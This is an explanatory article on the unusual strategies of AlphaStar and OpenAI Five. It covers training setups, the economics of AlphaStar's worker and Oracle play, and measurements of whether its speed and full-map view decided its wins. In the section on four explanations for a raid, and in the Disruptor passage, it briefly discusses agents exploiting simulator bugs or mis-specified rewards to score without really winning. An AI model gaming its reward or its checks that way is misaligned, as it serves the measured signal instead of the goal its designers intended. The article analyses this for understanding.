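# Surprising strategies in AI play of real-time strategy games, and what they show about learned policies

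## What are real-time strategy games, and what makes an agent's strategy surprising?

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are video games in which players gather resources, put up buildings, raise armies and fight, all at the same time and without taking turns. They can usually see only part of the map. StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is among the best known, and people play it professionally. Computers were bad at such games for a long time. In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced tools for training programs on the game and noted that even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs of the day.

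That changed within two years. By the end of December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten two professional StarCraft II players. In April 2019 the program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a related team game. One of the beaten StarCraft professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that the program had shown him strategies he "hadn't thought of before". Such a strategy may be a discovery about the game, but it may also work only for a player with a machine's reflexes, only against the opponents the program practised on, or only because the game has a bug.

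### A match from the first worker to the last attack

A competitive StarCraft II match usually has two players, who start in different parts of a map. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which determines the units and buildings that player can make. Each begins with one main building and a few workers (twelve when AlphaStar played). The workers carry minerals from nearby crystals back to the main building, and continue for the rest of the game unless they are killed or given another job. A second resource, vespene gas, comes from geysers and is needed for the more advanced units.

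How a player spends the first minerals is already a strategic choice. A new worker costs minerals at once and earns them back over the following minutes, so a player who keeps buying workers will be rich later but weak for now. A player who buys soldiers early is stronger at first but poorer later. Buildings cost minerals too. Some produce soldiers, and some raise the supply limit, which caps how many units a player can have. Others mainly unlock the next step of the technology tree, the chain of requirements that leads to stronger units. After a few minutes, most players also buy a second base beside a fresh field of minerals.

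All this happens under what players call the fog of war, where a player sees only the ground near their own units and buildings. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) notes that players can predict their own side of the game quite well, because build times and the flow of resources follow known rules, but have to infer the opponent's side from the little they can see. Players therefore scout, and Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* explains that early on they can send a worker into the opponent's base to see what the opponent is building. Many soldiers and few workers mean that an attack is coming, while a second base makes one unlikely.

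The scout's report matters because a player's best response depends on what the opponent is doing. DeepMind compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy. Roughly, a very early attack beats a player who spent everything on growth, solid defence beats the early attack, and growth beats solid defence.

In the middle of the game, players raid each other's workers, fight over new bases and change their armies to suit what they have seen. At some point, one side judges itself strong enough to attack. If it defeats the defending army, it moves on to the buildings. A player formally wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, though a beaten human player usually concedes first. According to Vinyals and colleagues, games last from a few minutes to an hour.

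Players divide the work into macro and micro. In Blizzard's *The Big Picture on Macro and Micro*, macro covers production, resource counts and the general position of the army. Micro is handling single units or small groups in a fight, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of range before it dies. A person has one pair of hands and sees only a small part of the map at a time, so time spent on micro is time taken from the economy. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM). According to Vinyals and colleagues, people typically manage between 30 and 300, and professionals often spike above 500.

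### Dota 2

Dota 2 descends from Defense of the Ancients, a map that fans built inside Warcraft III, an earlier real-time strategy game from Blizzard. Many players now put Dota 2 in a separate genre, the multiplayer online battle arena, but Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) call it a real-time strategy game in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and the label is fair for the study of strategy. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team loses when the other side destroys its central structure, the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero instead of an army. Small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, constantly march towards the enemy base, and heroes earn gold by killing them and spend it on items that make them stronger. Players have no workers to manage, but they still act simultaneously, see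 only the ground near their own side's units and buildings, and have to choose between fighting now and getting richer for a later fight.

### How a program learns to play

An agent is a program that observes a game and acts in it. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. Berner and colleagues define a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. This can be written as $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$ given everything observed so far. In OpenAI Five, the function was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. This definition does not include a plan, and when people speak of an agent's "strategy" they mean a pattern they see in its play.

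The reward is a number that the agent receives as it plays, and training tries to make the total as large as possible. The obvious reward for a competitive game is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. But the agent receives it only once, after thousands of actions, with no indication of which ones mattered. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also offered the game's own running score, which rises as a player mines and falls as units die. This score gives constant feedback, but they report that it correlates with winning only "to some extent". Berner and colleagues had the same problem in Dota 2 and added reward signals based on things such as deaths and resources, so their agent maximised something close to winning but not identical to it.

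Reinforcement learning turns rewards into a policy. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, contrasts it with learning from a database of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a new state and a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned rewards. It seeks the policy with the largest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, which has no term for playing as people do. Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

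Imitating human games is a form of supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. The program sees recorded situations and adjusts itself until it predicts what the human player did next. DeepMind started AlphaStar this way, and the agent trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in computer player at its "Elite" level in 95% of games. That opponent is scripted, which means it follows handwritten rules. This makes it narrow and, in the judgement of Vinyals and colleagues, easy to exploit. DeepMind put Elite at about the level of a human in the gold league, far below a professional. An agent trained by imitation picks up human habits, including bad ones, and its play can then drift away from them during reinforcement learning.

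In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and it doesn't need human opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. AlphaStar used a league, which is a population of such opponents. An agent trained only through self-play may never have encountered moves that its copies and earlier versions don't make.

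The training distribution is the range of opponents, maps, rules and situations an agent meets in training. It was narrow in some respects for the AlphaStar agents of December 2018, which played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, in one version of the game. OpenAI Five played 17 of the 117 heroes in Dota 2, and its developers varied the heroes and their items from game to game because they thought the agent needed varied training to cope with the variety of human opponents.

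An agent generalises when it stays strong outside that range, but it also has to generalise to some extent inside it. Plaat conservatively estimates that StarCraft has $10^{1685}$ possible states, so practically every position in a full game is new to the agent in its details. A policy that had only memorised its training games would be useless early in the game. Agents differ in how far they can generalise.

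### When a strategy counts as surprising

A surprising strategy is one that competent players did not use or expected to fail. An agent's success is more interesting when experts had tried the strategy and dropped it than when nobody had tried it, because the result then contradicts their experience rather than just a habit, and the difference needs to be explained.

StarCraft has plenty of room for untried strategies. By DeepMind's count, AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ legal actions at an average step, and human players, who learn from each other and copy what wins tournaments, have explored a small and rather clustered part of what the game allows. But strangeness alone doesn't make an agent's strategy surprising, because most untried strategies in StarCraft are untried because they are terrible, and an agent that loses with one has just played badly.

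Some surprises are about the agent rather than its strategy. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, the second professional to lose to AlphaStar, was struck by its "very human style of gameplay", which he had not expected from a machine. DeepMind also reported that early agents in the league favoured very quick all-or-nothing attacks, which agents dropped later in training. Human players know these attacks well and call them "cheese", so they don't count as surprising strategies, though they may look odd to a newcomer.

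What competent players expect also depends on the date. StarCraft II players each began with six workers until the 2015 expansion Legacy of the Void raised the number to twelve. According to PCGamesN's *Blizzard just dropped a game-changing Starcraft 2 update*, that change ended the "6-Pool", a very early Zerg attack that had been a standard threat. In 2026 Blizzard cut the number to eight (*StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*), and PCGamesN expected faster and more aggressive openings to start surprising players again. On 1 October, Kicevski (2026) reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that a patch undoing most of that year's overhaul had gone to public testing. The same opening can be routine, impossible or surprising in different versions of a game, so a claim that an agent surprised experts should specify the version.

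### Four explanations for one raid

Suppose that in the fourth minute of every game, an agent leaves its base almost empty and sends four ranged soldiers around the edge of the map to shoot the enemy's workers. Experts are sure that the raid loses more than it gains, yet the agent keeps winning. This example is made up, but the four possible explanations for it cover most of the real cases.

The raid may be a good strategy even against an opponent who expects it and defends as well as anyone can. Losing the workers would still hurt the opponent more than losing the four soldiers would hurt the agent. In that case the experts misjudged the trade, and they could copy the raid and win with it too.

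The raid may instead work only when the agent plays it. The agent pulls each soldier back the instant its health runs low, while fending off a counter-attack at the other end of the map within the same second. No human player can do both, and without the perfect retreats the soldiers die before they do enough damage to justify the resources spent on them. This is an interface-dependent strategy, one that is strong only because of how the agent sees the game or how fast and precisely it acts. The wins are real, but they aren't evidence that a human player or a slower agent should try the raid.

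Perhaps the raid beats only opponents like those in training, which all kept their whole army at the front gate and left the back of the base open. If an opponent left a few soldiers beside its workers, the raiders would die, and the agent's own undefended base would fall a minute later.

The remaining possibility is that the raid relies on a flaw. For example, a programming error might let soldiers shoot from a ledge behind the workers where nothing can hit them. This is usually called a simulator exploit, a way of scoring well that relies on a flaw or gap in the game, its rules or its reward. If the reward counts dead workers, the agent can collect a large reward in games it loses. If a tournament stops play after ten minutes and gives the win to the richer side, the agent can win with a raid that would have lost a longer game.

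A spectator would see much the same thing in every case: four soldiers kill the workers, and the agent wins. The explanations differ only in what they predict about future games. Slowing the agent down defeats the raid that depends on perfect retreats, placing a guard beside the workers defeats the one that relies on careless opponents, and repairing the ledge defeats the one that relies on the bug. The sound raid still works after all three changes. Real strategies can also be mixtures. If a raid roughly breaks even for a person but is excellent for a machine, it is partly sound and partly a matter of speed, and someone would have to measure how much each contributes.

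### Why "generalises" and "exploits" are not opposites

Good players exploit their opponents' weaknesses all the time, so a strategy that does this isn't necessarily worse than one that generalises. MaNa, who was one of the strongest players in the world, said after his defeat that he had realised how much of his own play "relies on forcing mistakes" and on exploiting human reactions. If a player notices that the opponent never scouts, they are playing worse than they could if they don't punish it.

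Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this trade-off. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to this opponent is to always play paper, which earns an average of $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$ of a point per game. Choosing each move at random with equal probability earns an average of zero against any opponent. But if the opponent notices the constant paper and switches to scissors, the paper player loses every game. Game theorists call this weakness exploitability, defined as how much the best possible counter-strategy would gain against a given policy. Always playing paper has the highest possible exploitability because scissors beats it every time.

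How good the paper player is therefore depends on how it responds when its opponent switches. A strong human player goes back to mixing, or moves to rock. An agent that learned in training that paper wins, and never faced an opponent who switched, may keep playing paper, which did no harm while the opponent was making the mistake but does now.

For the same reason, a famous victory is weaker evidence than it seems. After their agent beat the Dota 2 champions, Berner and colleagues wrote that a single match of that kind shows a very high level of skill but "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can come up with. Two games against one team cover very few of the conditions that could change, and those conditions can change separately. A strategy might work on a new map but fail against a new opponent, or beat every human player but stop working once the agent has to move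 a camera as they do. Even the sound raid is sound only under a given set of rules. A patch that made workers cheaper to replace could make the raid ineffective without showing that the agent had been wrong.

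## What did AlphaStar do that surprised StarCraft professionals?

DeepMind tested two quite different versions of AlphaStar against human players, and their tactics are easily confused. The best-known odd tactics all come from the first version, which could play only Protoss, and only against Protoss. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates its match against TLO to 12 December 2018 and its match against MaNa to 19 December. It won both 5–0, and DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. The second version could play all three races and faced ranked players online later in 2019, under tighter limits on its speed and its view of the map. DeepMind published those results on 30 October 2019.

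### What each version achieved

The win over TLO was less impressive than it looks from the score, because he was a professional Zerg player and had to play Protoss. DeepMind put his Protoss at grandmaster level, the top league of the public rankings. MaNa was a Protoss specialist, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. The agents had trained for another week by the time they played him.

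TLO and MaNa each played five games against AlphaStar. DeepMind drew a different agent from its league for each game, so "AlphaStar" was a group of players with different habits. In an ordinary series, a professional who loses the first game to a strange opening can prepare for it in the second. TLO and MaNa had much less chance to do that. MaNa did win the eleventh game, a live exhibition in January against a newer prototype.

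*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which consisted of three main agents, one for each race, trained for 44 days. They played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, which picked their opponents. The final agents played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. Their ratings on Blizzard's scale were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* places AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, which would leave roughly 135 people ahead of it.

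TLO was probably one of those people. To check their way of calculating ratings, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, a little above AlphaStar's rating with its best race. So the later version, with more training and all three races, rated slightly below a man the earlier version had beaten 5–0. These results are compatible because TLO had played that match with his second race, the later agents worked under stricter limits, and a rating from many online games measures something different from five games against strangers. Still, "grandmaster level" shouldn't be read as "better than the professionals". Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, pointed out that the October version had won some games against professionals and lost others, rather than going "50-0 against pros".

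Opponents in the online games didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and rarely had a reason to study how it played. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't directly measure how far people could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

### More workers than the minerals need

A standard base has eight mineral patches, and players aim for about 16 workers on them. Only one worker can mine a patch at a time. While one walks back to the main building with its load, a second can mine, so two workers keep a patch busy most of the time and a third spends much of its time waiting. The game also displays 16 as the full number for a base, which encourages the habit. Players briefly go over 16 when a new base is nearly finished, but otherwise they prefer to spend the minerals on something else.

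AlphaStar's agents kept building workers past the point where players normally stop. This looked like a beginner's mistake to professionals, because when to stop is one of the first things players learn about managing an economy. DeepMind listed it among the strategies that replaced the league's early rushes, and described the benefit as "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers".

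It is possible to work out roughly what the extra workers are worth. In 2010 a player measured mining rates in the game, and PiousFlea (2010), in *Scientifically measuring mining speed*, reported that eight patches yield about 672 minerals a minute with 16 workers and about 816 with 24. (These are minutes on the game's clock at the time, which ran faster than a real one. That changes the totals but not the comparison.) Each of the first 16 workers therefore brings in 42 minerals a minute, and each of the next eight brings in

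$$\frac{816 - 672}{8} = 18.$$

A worker costs 50 minerals. Each of the first 16 workers mines that much in about 1.2 minutes, while a surplus worker takes about 2.8 minutes. A surplus worker still recovers its cost if it survives and the game lasts long enough.

Now suppose that one player has 16 workers on minerals and another has 20, and that a raid kills four of each player's workers.

| | Player with 16 workers | Player with 20 workers |
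|---|---|---|
| Income before the raid, per minute | 672 | 744 |
| Workers left after the raid | 12 | 16 |
| Income after the raid, per minute | 504 | 672 |
| Share of income lost | 25% | about 10% |

Before the raid, the second player earned only 72 more minerals a minute than the first. Afterwards the gap was 168, because the raid in effect removed the second player's four least productive workers.

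The second player had to pay 200 minerals for this protection. The same minerals would buy two Zealots, the basic Protoss melee soldiers, which are probably worth more than four workers standing in a queue if the opponent attacks the base itself in the next minute. If no attack comes, the extra workers bring in 72 minerals per minute and repay their cost after about 2.8 minutes ($200 / 72$). If the raid comes, the first player has to spend 200 minerals on replacements to get back to 16 workers, and then both players have bought the same number.

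The first player loses time. A main building makes one worker about every 17 seconds on that clock, so this player is short of four workers for the first 17 seconds, then three, then two, then one. That adds up to 170 seconds of one worker's labor, or about 119 minerals, slightly less than the mineral cost of one Stalker, a common Protoss soldier. This saving is useful early in the game but not huge.

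Surplus workers earn more once the player opens a new base. A player with 20 workers can immediately move four of them there, raising each one's income from 18 minerals a minute to 42. The old base still brings in 672 a minute and the new one adds 168, for a total of 840. A player with 16 workers gains almost nothing by moving them, since they all already earn the full rate, and has to build more first. For a player who is about to expand anyway, building extra workers mostly means building them a little before they are needed.

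Building extra workers is defensible on these numbers, and the table may slightly understate its value. The calculation treats all surplus workers as equally inefficient, but a 17th and an 18th worker can mine at close to the full rate on the patches farthest from the main building. Whether the extra workers are worth building then depends on how often opponents raid. They are valuable in a league full of agents that attack each other's workers, but against an opponent who skips the raids and attacks with everything at once, they leave 200 fewer minerals for defence.

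AlphaStar's ten wins don't show whether building extra workers was right. It also won many fights by controlling its soldiers better, and a player who does that can win even with an inefficient economy, so the extra workers may have helped or hurt. MaNa, a strong player, thought the idea was worth trying himself.

### Giving up two Oracles

The Oracle is a Protoss flying unit with a beam that kills workers very quickly. It is fragile and does badly against soldiers that can shoot upwards. Professionals normally fly one or two into the opponent's mineral line, kill what they can and leave before the defenders arrive. An Oracle that escapes can return later, so the opponent has to keep some defenders at home for as long as it is alive. Players who lose one have usually stayed too long.

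According to DeepMind, agents in the AlphaStar league came to sacrifice two Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. Two Oracles cost 300 minerals and 300 gas, which is a lot to lose in the first minutes of a game.

DeepMind didn't report how many workers such a raid killed, but we can estimate from the mining figures how many it would need to kill. Chasing 16 workers away from the minerals for 15 seconds, without killing any, costs the opponent 168 minerals. If the Oracles also kill eight workers, replacing them costs 400 minerals, and an opponent with one main building to make them loses about 430 more in mining before the last replacement arrives. On paper, the raid can pay for itself even if both Oracles die, but it is a disaster if it kills only two or three workers.

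The timing of the raid may matter more than the total mining lost. For a minute or two, the opponent is spending on workers instead of soldiers and has probably pulled the army back to deal with the raid. A player with an attack ready at that moment gains more than the lost mining alone, but without one the raid has only lost the player two expensive units.

AlphaStar's agents surprised professionals by treating Oracles as expendable in raids, though professionals routinely raided with Oracles themselves. There is less evidence for this tactic than for some of AlphaStar's others, because DeepMind described the sacrifice as something that developed in the league, not as the move that won a particular game against TLO or MaNa. It evidently worked well enough against other agents to survive there. The same agents also built spare workers, and the two habits may be connected, because raids make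 spare workers more useful. Raids must then kill more workers to be worthwhile. This is a guess, but it would explain why both habits seemed odd to people who played in a different environment.

### Armies of Stalkers and Disruptors

A Stalker is a ranged Protoss soldier that can learn to "blink", or teleport a short distance. Professionals rely on Stalkers early because they are mobile and can shoot both ground and air units. Later, professionals add stronger units, partly because the opponent can build Immortals, heavy walkers that easily beat Stalkers in a straight fight. An army of only Stalkers should normally lose to a group of Immortals.

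Some of AlphaStar's agents kept building Stalkers anyway. In one game against MaNa, an agent attacked his army from three sides at once, blinked wounded Stalkers out of range and sent them back in, and beat a force with many Immortals. This works because a nearly dead Stalker does as much damage per shot as one at full health. A Stalker that retreats misses a few seconds of firing, but if it dies, the player loses the 125 minerals and 50 gas spent on it and all the damage it would have done in the rest of the battle. Human players do this too, but not with so many Stalkers in so many places. How much of the advantage came from AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map is a separate question.

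The experts' low opinion of massed Stalkers may have been right for human players, since the strategy's success probably depended at least in part on the agent's interface. The agent also saved the resources that a human player would have put into more advanced technology, and could use them to build more Stalkers.

AlphaStar's use of Disruptors looks even stranger. A Disruptor fires a slow ball of energy that the player steers towards the enemy. After a short delay, the ball explodes and badly damages everything nearby, including the player's own units. Professionals usually add a few Disruptors to a larger army, but PCGamesN reported that AlphaStar favoured unusual armies with "tonnes of Disruptors" in its games against TLO. A large group of them can threaten a whole army in one volley and force the opponent to scatter or retreat. AlphaStar's use of them was flawed, though, because it also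 damaged its own units.

AlphaStar's use of Disruptors was also partly the result of a setting chosen by DeepMind's researchers. To keep its league varied, DeepMind gave some agents objectives besides winning, such as building more of a certain unit. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained after the broadcast that one agent "liked" Disruptors because it received a reward of 1 for a win, but 2 for a win in which it had built at least one. An agent with that reward has a reason to build a Disruptor even when another unit would be more useful. A single Disruptor was enough to earn the bonus, and the agent still had to win, so the results do show that an army full of Disruptors can beat a good player. They don't show that an agent would have chosen that army without the bonus.

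### Attacks that weren't all-in

AlphaStar's choice of buildings also surprised MaNa. Early in his games, he saw that it had many buildings for producing soldiers and few signs of advanced technology. When a human player does this, it usually means an all-or-nothing attack is coming, so MaNa prepared for one. He said afterwards that he had been very afraid of losing within the next minute, had become too defensive and had managed his economy badly.

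The decisive attack MaNa expected never came. He later realised that in the first five games AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always had an economy that could keep going. It attacked, withdrew when the fight went badly and kept producing. MaNa's conclusion from scouting was sensible, but it was based on how human players usually play.

This probably gave AlphaStar an advantage in every game, because an opponent who over-defends falls behind even without losing a unit. That advantage should shrink once people know about it. MaNa thought his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage, and PCGamesN reported a similar remark from the broadcast, that people rarely see such strategies in high-level play and so find them hard to predict and counter. TLO had practised for his match mostly against fairly standard openings. He said that he had never faced AlphaStar's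 way of playing before, and that his inexperience with Protoss showed when he did.

### The October 2019 games

The version that played online is harder to summarise, because the professionals who praised it mostly described its style rather than particular builds. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a third StarCraft professional, called its play "unimaginably unusual" in comments published by DeepMind, and said it made him question how much of the game's possibilities professionals had explored. He credited the unusual play to the league. TLO gave more specific praise, for the agent's judgement of its strategic position and of when to start or leave a fight. Professionals already value these skills, so his comment is more praise for good play than evidence of a new strategy.

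This version was probably the less strange of the two. During training, Vinyals and colleagues penalised agents for choosing differently from an agent trained only on human games. They also found that the league's exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in others, experimented with different armies more rapidly than the main agents did. Only main agents played people online, so the league's oddest strategies may never have faced a human opponent. Some of those strategies probably worked only against one particular agent.

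Kelazhur's comment is also hard to reconcile with MaNa's remark in January about how human the play seemed. The two were describing different versions of AlphaStar, and perhaps different aspects of its play. An agent that learned from human games can move its units and lay out its base much as people do and still make choices that no professional would make.

### What the professionals thought

After the January broadcast, the two players who had lost to AlphaStar praised it. TLO told DeepMind that it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head", which is more precise than saying it invented new ones. Workers, Oracles and Stalkers were all familiar units, but AlphaStar differed in how many it built or how readily it gave them up.

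They were more critical when they answered questions from the public. MaNa said that the best part of AlphaStar's game was its unit control, and that it had won whenever the two sides had similar numbers of units. He saw few moments when a crucial decision settled a game, and he attributed its victories to mechanics. He thought the worst part was its failure to develop its technology. It kept trying to win with basic units, including the massed Stalkers that had looked like a bold choice, and made hardly anything else.

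After he and MaNa had watched all ten replays, TLO agreed that the choice of units looked like a weakness. He also thought that the agents paid too little attention to ramps and narrow passages, where a small force can hold off a large one, and that they often pulled back too many units to deal with a minor raid. AlphaStar had attacked up ramps in games it won, against the usual advice. TLO's criticism suggests that these attacks at least partly reflected a gap in its knowledge, which its control of the fight had hidden.

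By October the published comments were warmer again, but the commenters were no longer outsiders. TLO had joined the project and is an author of the scientific paper. He had advised DeepMind on making AlphaStar's limits fair, and he is also the professional who approves those limits in the paper. MaNa and Kelazhur had given advice too, according to the paper's acknowledgements. DeepMind chose which of the three players' remarks to publish, and it shortened MaNa's. The players may have been sincere, and their detailed observations are still useful, but three advisers quoted in an announcement don't show what professionals in general thought.

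MaNa found it exciting that the agent had developed its own strategies, and said that the new limits on its actions and camera made for compelling games. He added that, as a professional, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". That may be the most informative comment, because DeepMind published it despite having good reason to prefer unmixed praise. It also fits the rough consensus Irpan had come across outside the project, which was that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway through very good mechanics.

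## How much of AlphaStar's play depended on its speed and its view of the map?

MaNa thought that AlphaStar had beaten him through unit control, but in January 2019 DeepMind credited the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and not to faster clicking, faster reactions or a better view of the map. The disagreement matters because any odd tactic that needed a machine's speed depended on AlphaStar's interface with the game.

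### DeepMind's case

AlphaStar was slower on average than the people it beat. It made 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed.

A human player sees one screen of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see the rest, but the AlphaStar agents that played in December 2018 had no camera. The game gave them a list of every unit their side could see, anywhere on the map, with details such as its position and health. The fog of war still hid everything else. DeepMind argued that this mattered little, because the agents shifted their attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. It also trained a version that had to move a camera, and that version's internal rating passed 7,000, almost as high as that of a version trained without one.

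The camera test supports only part of DeepMind's conclusion. It varied AlphaStar's view of the map but not its speed, so it can't show whether AlphaStar's wins depended on speed. The ratings came from DeepMind's own leaderboard of agents, and MaNa beat an early camera version in the January exhibition.

### What the averages leave out

A whole-game average doesn't show short bursts of actions, and a few seconds of fighting can decide a StarCraft match. Irpan (2019) listed DeepMind's limits for the December agents as 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, and an agent could make most of them within one second. Viewers of the broadcast saw the game's counter reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 during fights. The counter can record one decision by the agent as up to three actions, which probably explains some of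 the gap between those readings and the official limits.

The human averages are inflated too. Players press keys that change nothing, partly to keep their hands warm, so StarCraft players count "effective" actions per minute (EPM) separately. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added to its announcement that TLO's figure was so high because of rapid-fire hotkeys and his key setup, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This weakens the comparison of averages, since effective actions in a burst are the ones that win fights.

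AlphaStar also never missed a click, because it selected units directly instead of using a mouse, even when units overlapped. Its list of units gave it another advantage against Dark Templars, Protoss soldiers that are invisible apart from a faint shimmer. A busy human player can easily overlook the shimmer, but the list included the Dark Templar and its position. Irpan described a game in which MaNa's Dark Templars came into view and AlphaStar immediately began building Observers, the units that reveal them.

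In a critique of AlphaStar, Aleksi Pietikäinen found that the agent exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time, according to the LessWrong discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster*. Boing Boing summarised his theory about why DeepMind allowed this. He theorised that AlphaStar had learned useless clicking from human replays and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to set the limit high enough to leave room for useful actions. This is plausible for the December agents, but later agents played well with a much lower limit, so the habit can't have been a permanent obstacle.

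Some people thought the critics gave AlphaStar too little credit. Irpan pointed out that older StarCraft programs made thousands of actions per minute and were still far below professional level. Good micro also takes judgement, because players must constantly decide whether to fight or retreat without knowing the enemy's full army. A commenter on a copy of AI Impacts' article argued that people can click fast enough to control single units but can't work out the right clicks in time. If that is right, AlphaStar's advantage was partly in thinking speed, and calling it "just clicking" is unfair. Human players would still be unable to copy the tactic, because they couldn't think fast enough.

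### Measuring the fights

In September 2019, Rick Korzekwa tried to work out for AI Impacts how much AlphaStar's speed mattered. He began with the second game against MaNa, where AlphaStar looked slower by every simple measure. It averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds averaged 495 APM to MaNa's 615. (These averages for the whole game are well below DeepMind's, which cover all the games and may count actions differently.) But MaNa reached his peak early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game.

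Korzekwa therefore needed to know how fast professionals are when they fight. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 replays, 15 of which he could use. He split the games into five-second stretches, identified each player's three fastest stretches, and watched the replays to see whether the player was in combat. He also measured two to four other combat stretches for each player.

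Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM). In combat, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. The highest were hard to interpret because they included actions unrelated to fighting. Joona "Serral" Sotala, one of the best players in the world, kept up 600 APM for ten seconds just after two battles, but many of those actions were the same order to produce a unit, which a player can repeat by holding down a key. Excluding such actions, Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anyone had passed 400 to 450 APM in combat.

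In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds of combat 14 times, and exceeded 500 six times, without wasted clicks. One professional won a game without exceeding 215 APM in any combat stretch Korzekwa measured, while AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa.

Korzekwa listed several reasons to doubt his results. Reddit users may have pointed him to the wrong players. He isn't an expert, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. His software sometimes misplaced actions by a few seconds, which matters when the stretches last only five seconds. He also had no strong reason for choosing that length. These problems make the exact numbers uncertain, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to remove the gap.

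Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, but that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics thought. His measurements are good evidence that AlphaStar was faster in fights. They can't show how many games a slower AlphaStar would have lost, because it might have played differently, and MaNa would then have played differently too.

### Why speed changes which army is best

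AlphaStar's massed Stalkers show how a speed advantage can lead to a different strategy. Teleporting wounded Stalkers out of a fight is more useful to a player who can do it reliably.

Suppose that whenever the enemy concentrates its fire on a Stalker, the player saves it with probability $p$, and that a rescued Stalker recovers before it returns. It then withstands on average

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

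attacks, counting the one that kills it. A player who saves half of the wounded Stalkers gets two attacks' worth of survival from each, while one who saves nine in ten gets ten. The second player's army costs the same but lasts five times as long. Real fights are less generous, because the Stalkers don't recover fully and can't shoot while they are away. Still, the benefit grows faster and faster as $p$ approaches 1, so a moderate difference in control can make a very large difference to the value of the unit.

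Immortals gain much less than Stalkers from quick control because they are slow and can't teleport. Massing Stalkers is a mistake for a player with ordinary reflexes, because Immortals beat them, but Stalkers may be the best unit in the game for a player who saves nearly all of them. Training rewards an agent for winning with the control it has, so the agent can settle on massed Stalkers without having discovered anything that human players had overlooked.

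Attacking from three sides, as AlphaStar did against MaNa, is demanding because the number of commands needed grows with the number of fronts. If the enemy takes two seconds to wound a Stalker badly, and each rescue takes four commands (select the Stalker, teleport it away, select it again and send it back), then one front requires 120 actions per minute, which a professional can manage. Three fronts require 360, slightly above the usual range of combat peaks that Korzekwa found. These timings are invented, but the total grows with each front whatever they are. The player also has to jump between three parts of the map without misclicking, whereas an agent without a camera doesn't need to jump at all.

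Irpan thought that the build might work only with superhuman micro and that it was too early to say whether people should copy it. He suggested tightening the action limits, especially over periods as short as a second, to see what would happen. If AlphaStar was relying too heavily on its Stalker control, it would have to learn something else.

### The October 2019 limits

DeepMind tightened the limits for the version that played online. According to Scientific American, it wanted to make sure that AlphaStar was "truly out-thinking and not just out-clicking" people. Vinyals and colleagues allowed their agents at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. The game's counter may record one such action as three, because it can include choosing units, what they do and a target. Moving the camera also counted as an action. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their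 AI that can play at Starcraft*, Vinyals said they also set limits over longer periods to keep the average reasonable.

The agents took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it. They decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes after several seconds, so an agent that had chosen a long wait could react late to a surprise attack.

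The new limits made fights on several fronts harder, but not necessarily impossible. In the invented example above, each rescue would take an agent two actions, one to teleport the Stalker away and one to send it back. Three fronts would need 180 of the 264 actions allowed each minute. If the agent also moved its camera for every rescue, they would need 270, which is over the limit.

The paper compares AlphaStar's effective actions per minute with those of people in online games. A peak here is the rate that a side exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

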